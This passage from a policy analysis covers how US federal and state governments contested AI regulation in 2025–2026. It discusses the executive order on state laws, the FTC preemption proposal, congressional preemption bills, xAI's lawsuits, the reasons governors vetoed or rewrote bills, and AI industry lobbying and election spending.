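| Publish a list of onerous state laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | Missed; no list appears to have followed |
| Deny leftover broadband money to states on the list | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | Postponed, perhaps until mid-2027 |
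| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | Proposal published in July |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list | Deadline depends on the missing list |

The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) gives the new group the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The department's intervention in Colorado was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026). The task force's role in the intervention is unclear because the department's announcement never mentioned the group, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

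Jenner & Block also noticed that the department made no argument about interstate commerce in its complaint, although that is the first legal ground suggested in the order. The argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pork sold there. Under that ruling, a state law is not invalid merely because it has large effects in other states.

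Other steps depend on the Commerce Department's list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the department had neither finished nor announced it. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, had presumed that Colorado's 2024 act would be on the list. Colorado repealed that act in May, so a list published now would need other examples.

The FCC's step could be the most important one for frontier developers, because the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws consist mostly of duties to disclose and report, which a federal disclosure standard would displace. But the order gives the FCC 90 days from when Commerce publishes its list, so that period has not started unless Commerce has published it. The FCC would also have to show that Congress, which set it up to regulate communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, gave it power over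 AI models.

#### The broadband money

The order revived Cruz's idea of using BEAD, this time without a vote in Congress. About $21 billion of the program's money was left over after the states had planned their networks, and they had hoped to spend it on things like helping people get online. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which leaves open whether federal law allows it at all.

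Five days before the March deadline, the official in charge said NTIA needed more time to review comments and meet state broadband officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). At a House hearing on June 30, she promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The notice issued on September 3 directed part of the money to homes and businesses that still had no service. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that NTIA would decide on other uses once it knew what this extra round would cost.

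That round could take 97 days to settle which addresses qualify, 90 days for bidding and 90 days for federal approval. If the agency waits for the round to finish, states will not learn the rules for the remaining money until June 2027. Until then, the threat gives a state little reason to repeal its AI laws, because states without such laws are waiting for the same money.

The order also calls on every agency to consider making other grants conditional on a state either having no conflicting AI law or agreeing not to enforce the one it has while the grant lasts. The order sets no deadline for this review and does not require agencies to publish the results.

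#### How states responded

Direct pressure on legislators may have achieved more than the order's formal steps. Lawmakers stripped down the Tennessee bill after the White House intervened, and the administration also opposed Utah's HB 286, which never became law. Squire Patton Boggs attributed Colorado's effort to replace its AI law partly to federal pressure, though the state's governor and attorney general had wanted changes since 2024.

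Larger states still passed AI laws after Trump signed the order. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Connecticut and Illinois passed their laws the following spring. Six months after the order, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI, usually with narrower bills than those governors had blocked earlier.

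### The FTC's proposal

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments until July 31 on a proposed policy statement applying that ban to AI. According to the proposal, a company that distorts its system's output for an undisclosed ideological purpose may be deceiving customers who expect accuracy. The Commission argues that a state law that pushes a company to do this conflicts with the federal ban and is therefore "impliedly preempted". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit adds that, under the proposal, a company could not defend itself by showing that it had obeyed state law.

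The proposal's main example was Colorado's AI Act, which the legislature had already replaced. Among the laws in force, Illinois's 2024 civil rights amendment fits the proposal better because it holds employers responsible for discriminatory effects. Under the FTC's theory, if a vendor that ranks applicants for a Chicago employer removes a penalty for career gaps because the penalty pushes women down the list, the vendor may have altered a truthful output to satisfy the state.

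That theory has two weaknesses. First, a ranking is a prediction of who will do a job well, so the version without the penalty may be more accurate. Second, even if it is less accurate, the vendor can tell the employer what it changed. Arnold & Porter (2026), another law firm, describes the proposal as aimed at *undisclosed* objectives. A vendor that discloses the change deceives nobody and can obey both laws, so it is hard to argue that they conflict.

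The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal (EFF, 2026). It argued that Section 5 does not let the FTC override state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that the FTC would itself violate the First Amendment by deciding which AI answers were accurate enough. xAI had similarly accused Colorado of dictating what its chatbot could say.

A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation. It describes how the FTC intends to use its powers, but judges do not have to accept the FTC's view of preemption, so a company that relied on the statement to ignore a state law would be taking a considerable risk.

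### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 the administration was also negotiating with members of Congress to block state AI laws in return for federal online safety measures, according to Stan (2026), *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The measures were the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act against unauthorized digital copies of people, and a national age-verification rule. Free-speech groups objected, and no such deal had become law by December.

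Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more detailed plan. Their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on June 4, would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate use. In exchange, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with over $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, and state attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules.

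According to Trahan's office, the draft would have preempted a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI-made content. The office said the draft would have "federalized" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, though Illinois's governor had not yet signed that state's bill. The text of the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

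The line between development and use would have been hard to draw. A rule that an employer must tell applicants about its software clearly governs use, and a rule that a developer must publish a safety framework probably governs development. Colorado's 2026 act falls in between, because it requires companies that build decision software to give customers documents on the types of training data and the known limitations. A vendor could have called that a rule on development, and Colorado would have answered that the act applies only to software used for consequential decisions.

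Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, called the preemption clause a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. In *Congress Should Do Something*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) judged the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought the preemption clause made it do more harm than good as written.

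On July 23 the sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In a summary released at the time, they promised uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting in place of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

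### What courts have decided about free speech

xAI, which had sued Colorado in April, also sued Minnesota. That state's HF 1606 bans "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of a person's intimate parts that were not in the original picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban restricted speech because of its content and covered too much lawful expression.

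xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. The judge refused on July 31, noting that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On September 4 the judge also denied a preliminary injunction, citing the delay and the lack of irreparable harm. The judge found that the public interest and the balance of harms tipped "steeply" toward the state. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI appealed the same day.

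The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, so the ruling is weak evidence about the constitutional question. Courts usually treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable harm, but xAI lost that advantage by waiting. In Colorado, the state agreed not to enforce its law, so neither lawsuit has yet produced a decision on whether regulating an AI model's output violates the First Amendment.

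Other challengers have won on free-speech grounds. The judge who struck down California's platform law also ruled that a companion law restricting deceptive AI-made election content violated the First Amendment. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they moderated hate speech and misinformation, because this forced them to speak on contested subjects.

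Those decisions threaten some state AI laws more than others. The Supreme Court has long let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, and a notice that software ranked a job applicant seems to be that kind of disclosure. Requiring a frontier developer to publish its assessment of whether its model could help build a weapon is more open to challenge, because the assessment involves more judgment. But the assessment concerns the safety of the company's own product, which is a more ordinary subject for regulation than a platform's views on hate speech.

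### One rule or many

In a letter to the Commerce Department released by the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, House members argued that a patchwork of state rules threatens US leadership in AI and could give China an advantage. They added that existing general laws protect consumers from many of the risks. In his order, Trump argued that the patchwork is especially hard on startups, which have fewer lawyers to work out what each state requires.

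The costs are real for companies that use hiring software. From January 2027, a retailer that ranks applicants with the same tool in four cities will have to ask a different question in each:

| City | When the main duties apply | What the retailer must do |
|---|---|---|
| New York | The score outweighs every other factor, overrules them or stands alone | Get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants |
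| Chicago | The retailer uses AI in hiring at all | Give notice, and answer for discriminatory effects |
| Denver | The ranking materially influences the decision | Give notice, explain rejections, and offer correction and review |
| Los Angeles | The tool replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | Give notice, assess risks, explain on request, and offer an opt-out or appeal in many cases |

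If a recruiter reads every application and treats the ranking as one factor among several, the retailer might owe applicants a notice in Chicago and Denver but nothing in the other two cities. Its lawyers would have to confirm this separately under each law.

The June draft would have left all of these laws in place because they regulate how AI is used. It would have suspended the frontier AI laws, which already share most of their definitions and for which OpenAI has written a single framework. The draft would therefore have removed the smaller part of the patchwork of state laws.

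There is still a reason to start with development. A retailer can follow local hiring rules in each city, as it does with minimum wages, but a developer trains one model for the whole country. If California required a safeguard during training and Illinois forbade it, the developer could not obey both. No state has yet passed a rule that conflicts with another state's in this way, and the argument will be much stronger if one does.

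Supporters of state action reply that the alternative has usually been no rule at all. The 2025 moratorium would have ended state enforcement for a decade without a federal substitute, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found little movement in Congress toward enacting any AI law. Congress has also drawn on state laws. The June draft used the same revenue threshold as the state frontier laws, and the same figures for deaths and damage in its definition of a catastrophe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, which California was the first state to require.

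The argument for letting states test AI laws depends on someone checking the results, and New York City went years without doing so. But a federal rule written in 2025 would have been based on even less evidence. Illinois's audits, due to begin in 2028, should show whether outsiders can verify a developer's safety promises. A three-year suspension of state laws, if passed in 2026, would have delayed those audits until 2029 unless Congress required its own.

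## Why did governors veto, delay or rewrite these laws?

Governors have so far stopped or changed more state AI laws than Congress, the president or the courts. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and SB 7 in California, and Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 in Virginia. Polis pressed for the rewrite of Colorado's law, and Hochul pressed for the rewrite of New York's. In Texas, the sponsor cut down his bill before either chamber voted on it. Newsom also signed SB 53 in California, and Pritzker signed SB 315 in Illinois. Both are laws on frontier AI that at least one major AI company supported.

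Reporters, lobbyists and the governors themselves have offered six explanations, and each predicts something different about these eight cases:

- Industry opposition: governors block what companies oppose and sign what they support, and rewritten texts move toward the companies' requests.
- Duties that are too broad or unclear: a governor who vetoes a bill will later sign a narrower or clearer one, even if companies still oppose it.
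- An approaching start date: changes come shortly before a law takes effect, and laws that have taken effect survive.
- Fear of losing business: governors resist rules that other states lack and accept rules that other states already have.
- Federal threats: changes follow federal action against state laws.
- Governors' ambitions: decisions change with elections and donors.

### Stated reasons and evidence of motive

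A veto message gives a governor's stated reasons, which may be sincere but incomplete. Drafts, letters and accounts from people in the negotiations are better evidence of motive. New York has the most evidence of this kind. Hochul said the RAISE Act was too vague, but the draft she sent legislators on December 9, 2025 mostly repeated California's law, which is no clearer. Senator Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office held to the California model and that legislators "could not get them to see our point of view".

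It is less clear who persuaded Hochul. Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, noted that a representative of Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, had said the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law. But Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing sources, that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the bill's wording and that Hochul's draft went further than the lobby had asked. Both accounts could be true if they concern different provisions. After Hochul signed the act, Tech:NYC (2025) praised its alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

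Both sides also raised money for Hochul while she was considering the bill. Bores, the Assembly sponsor, co-hosted an event in October that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election. Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC also held fundraisers. Dayen's sources suspected that she delayed her decision so she could collect from both sides. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations "have no impact on government decisions". An anonymous person who had read the governor's draft guessed that a hostile super PAC had "scared her", but did not claim to have heard this from Hochul.

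Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser told state senators that the 2024 act had "unintended and problematic consequences" and that they should delay it if they could not fix it (Weiser 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). Attorneys general rarely ask for less power, so his testimony is fairly good evidence that the act had drafting problems.

The talks at that August's special session broke down over a narrower question, how developers and deployers would share liability. According to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*, a compromise bill would have made them jointly liable for violations, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either. Senator Rodriguez removed its safe harbors, the conditions under which a company would have escaped that liability, and the deal fell apart by the following Monday. In a speech quoted in Clark Hill's *Colorado's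 AI Law Delayed Until June 2026*, he blamed "big tech companies" that "do not want compromise". The law firm also called the industry's lobbying decisive. IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* reported that consumer and labor groups had complained before the session that technology companies and investors "moved the goalposts". These accounts come mostly from the losing side, but the 2026 act fits them, since courts will divide fault between developer and deployer instead of holding each responsible for the full amount.

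San Francisco Public Press asked for Senator Wiener's correspondence with companies about SB 53, but California legislative officials declined to release it, citing an exemption for lawmakers' letters. For Virginia and Texas, little is public beyond the official record and politicians' statements.

### Testing the explanations

Industry opposition explains the content of these laws better than it explains whether governors signed them. SB 53 lost its audits and ended up close to what Anthropic had requested a year earlier. Business groups fight most bills that would regulate them, but some still become law. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 7 and its successor, SB 947, and Newsom signed SB 947.

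California's SB 7 and its 2026 version are the best evidence that broad duties mattered in their own right. Newsom objected mainly to SB 7's broad notice requirements. Days before passage, its sponsor had weakened the bill by removing workers' right to appeal and a ban on predicting their political beliefs or emotional state, according to LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*. Those changes left most of the notices in place, and Newsom vetoed the bill. The 2026 version dropped the requirement to give notice before use, and he signed it.

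Another of his stated reasons looks weaker in hindsight. Fisher Phillips quotes him saying that California should "assess the efficacy" of its new privacy rules before passing another law. He signed SB 947 three months before the rules on automated decisions were due to start, so nobody could have assessed how well they worked.

The explanation fits other cases less well. Virginia's legislators had already narrowed HB 2094 considerably, and Youngkin argued in his veto message that existing law was enough, an objection that redrafting could not have resolved. Newsom objected to SB 1047's compute threshold but later accepted the same threshold in SB 53.

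The first two explanations are hard to separate because companies also complain that duties are broad and vague. If a governor then narrows a bill, both explanations fit. Cases where the two predict different outcomes are more useful. SB 947 was narrow and business opposed it, and Newsom signed it. SB 315 relies on auditors to judge "substantial" compliance without settled standards, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and Pritzker signed it. With one case supporting each explanation, neither is clearly better.

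An approaching start date can explain when legislators act, but not what they decide. Colorado's lawmakers postponed their act five months before it was due to begin, then repealed it 47 days before the new date. They could have used the deadline to strengthen the act instead. Of the main laws that companies have had to obey, only New York's original text has been repealed, and the legislature had already promised to replace it. Once a law is in force, companies that have paid to comply have less reason to fight it, and officials no longer have to worry about a disruptive first day.

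Polis, Lamont and Youngkin all warned about losing business when dealing with laws on automated decisions, which apply to local employers, banks and landlords. Hochul's insistence on California's wording is consistent with the same concern, since a developer that already follows California's law would have little more to do to comply with a matching one. But Pritzker accepted an audit that no other state required. The governors may have sincerely feared losing business and still been wrong, because none of these cases shows how many firms a state would have lost.

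Federal threats came too late to explain most of the cases. The Virginia veto and the Texas rewrite came in March 2025, before the House passed its moratorium on state AI laws. Hochul sent her draft two days before Trump signed his executive order, although he had already announced it. The order was already in effect in the Illinois case, but the Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told Levy "we're pretty independent". The Justice Department's entry into xAI's lawsuit may have sped up Colorado's repeal, but Polis had wanted changes since 2024.

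Ambition is the hardest explanation to test, because a politician's ambitions rarely change between one bill and the next. Newsom was in his final term both when he vetoed SB 1047 and when he signed SB 53, and Polis and Youngkin could not run for another consecutive term either. Hochul could run again, and Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) raised her 2026 campaign and what unhappy technology donors might do as possible factors. Any governor might also want a higher office or an industry job later, but that applies to every bill, so it cannot explain why they signed one and vetoed another.

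In the table, "fits" means the timing, the text or the negotiations match the prediction, and "against" means they contradict it. "Stated" means the governor gave the reason but there is little other evidence for it.

| Case | Industry opposition | Broad or unclear duties | Start date | Losing business | Federal threats | Ambition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Fits | Mixed | Not relevant | Unclear | Against | Unclear |
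| HB 2094, vetoed | Unclear | Mixed | Not relevant | Stated | Against | Unclear |
| SB 7, vetoed | Mixed | Fits | Not relevant | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Colorado's 2024 act, delayed and replaced | Fits | Fits | Fits | Stated | Mixed | Unclear |
| New York's RAISE Act, rewritten | Fits | Stated | Not relevant | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Texas's HB 1709, rewritten by its sponsor | Unclear | Unclear | Not relevant | Unclear | Against | Not relevant |
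| SB 53, signed | Fits | Mixed | Not relevant | Against | Against | Unclear |
| SB 315, signed | Fits | Against | Not relevant | Against | Against | Unclear |

Counting the entries in each column would be a mistake because eight cases are too few to separate six explanations, especially when several causes were at work at once, as in Colorado. Newsom alone decided three of the cases. These are also famous bills, which usually means somebody fought hard over them, so industry opposition was bound to appear often.

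Lists of vetoes leave out bills that stall before reaching the governor. LAist reported that California's AB 1018 had more than 70 opponents in 2025 when Bauer-Kahan postponed it, partly to allow more talks with Newsom. Newsom never had to veto the bill, even if his doubts were what stopped it. Some of the opposition came from inside government. The policymaking body for the state's courts estimated that the bill would cost the state up to $300 million a year, although California's technology department had reported that no state agency used high-risk automated systems.

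### What companies and investors spent

The clearest figures for lobbying on a single subject are for the two frontier bills. The American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York, including on text messages to voters, Lapowsky reported. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) describes an effort by Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator to obtain a veto. The bill was rewritten instead. But 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill in polls, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received were in favor, according to San Francisco Public Press.

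The amount a company spent on lobbying does not show whether it wanted a bill stopped, passed or edited. Anthropic, for example, spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53, which it ended up endorsing. *The big winner of the special session* (Bzdek, 2025) reported that lobbying in Colorado reached a record $69.6 million in the 2023–24 fiscal year, more than double the level of a decade earlier, but that figure covers all subjects and does not separate out AI. In New York, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act.

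Far more money went into the 2026 elections. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on a race but cannot give money to candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife jointly gave another $25 million. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money pays for elections.

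Meta ran a separate operation aimed partly at the states. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Meta put $65 million into four super PACs and had taken back $25 million by August. Meta's California group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, now the governor-elect.

The largest fight was over Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's count for the two networks together is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores finished second to Assemblyman Micah Lasher.

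Bores had warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. His defeat could have that effect. But his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The result therefore doesn't show that voters rejected the RAISE Act or that the money spent against Bores decided the race. The attacks did not visibly deter legislators in Illinois, where the state Senate easily passed SB 315 a month before the primary, after the advertising had begun.

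The networks did worse in November. Two super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans either network supported in close races lost. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He took this as a sign that the networks knew how unpopular AI had become. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats, who won control of Congress.

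Spending shows what companies wanted and how badly, but not whether a governor would have decided differently without it, because companies spend most where the outcome is already in doubt. The amount is also a poor guide to influence. Advertising worth $300,000 may have helped cut the RAISE Act's maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million, while $15 million did not get Bores elected. Leading the Future did not exist until August 2025, so it cannot have influenced the veto of SB 1047, the veto of HB 2094 or the Texas rewrite. It released its first advertisement against Bores in the same week that Hochul sent her draft. That timing is suggestive, and a threat can influence a politician even if no money goes to her opponent, but the only evidence that one influenced Hochul is an anonymous guess.

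### What larger samples show

Most AI bills fail without a veto. Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a count of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, of which 219, or 21 percent, became law. *From Proposals to Enactment*, a conference paper, found that only 4.23 percent of federal AI bills had reached any final outcome.

Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, studied 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026 with a model that treats reaching a floor vote and becoming law as separate steps. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a vote. After that, agreement between the parties mattered most in whether a bill became law. The best-known cases fit this second finding only in part. Virginia's bill passed narrowly and the governor vetoed it, while Colorado's replacement bill and Illinois's frontier AI bill passed almost unanimously and became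 law. But Connecticut's 2025 bill had the support of most Republican senators and still failed because the Democratic governor opposed it. The chatbot laws of 2026 fit the finding better. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) counts six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control that enacted these laws or similar ones.

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) examines how a state's characteristics might explain why its AI bills fail. It also sorts 386 bills from all 50 states by theme and outcome as of October 2025. Of the 114 bills on responsible governance, which mostly set up institutions or rules for government itself, 44 (38.6 percent) became law. The rate was 15.5 percent for bills on transparency and trust, and lower still for bills protecting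 individuals. Bills that regulate state agencies face less opposition than bills that regulate businesses such as banks.

Denford and colleagues then looked for combinations of state characteristics, such as income, education and the governor's party, that went with each outcome. Richer and better-educated states had more failed bills. Rich, Democratic-leaning states also tended not to pass their bills, and the researchers suggest that powerful technology companies there may persuade legislators to stall. They call this speculation and did not measure lobbying. But states with stronger business environments had fewer failed bills, possibly because companies there help to write them. The method compares 50 states at one point in time and counts pending bills as "not passed", so it is weak evidence about any single decision.

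None of this work examines vetoes separately, and they are rare. In a less famous case in 2025, Polis vetoed Colorado's HB 1004, which would have banned algorithms that set rents. MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures* reports that he agreed landlords should not use software to inflate prices artificially, but feared that the bill would also outlaw legitimate tools. Newsom objected to SB 7 on similar grounds that autumn. A proper test would take every AI bill that reached a governor, including those signed without publicity, and, before looking at the outcome, record who opposed it and how broad its duties were.
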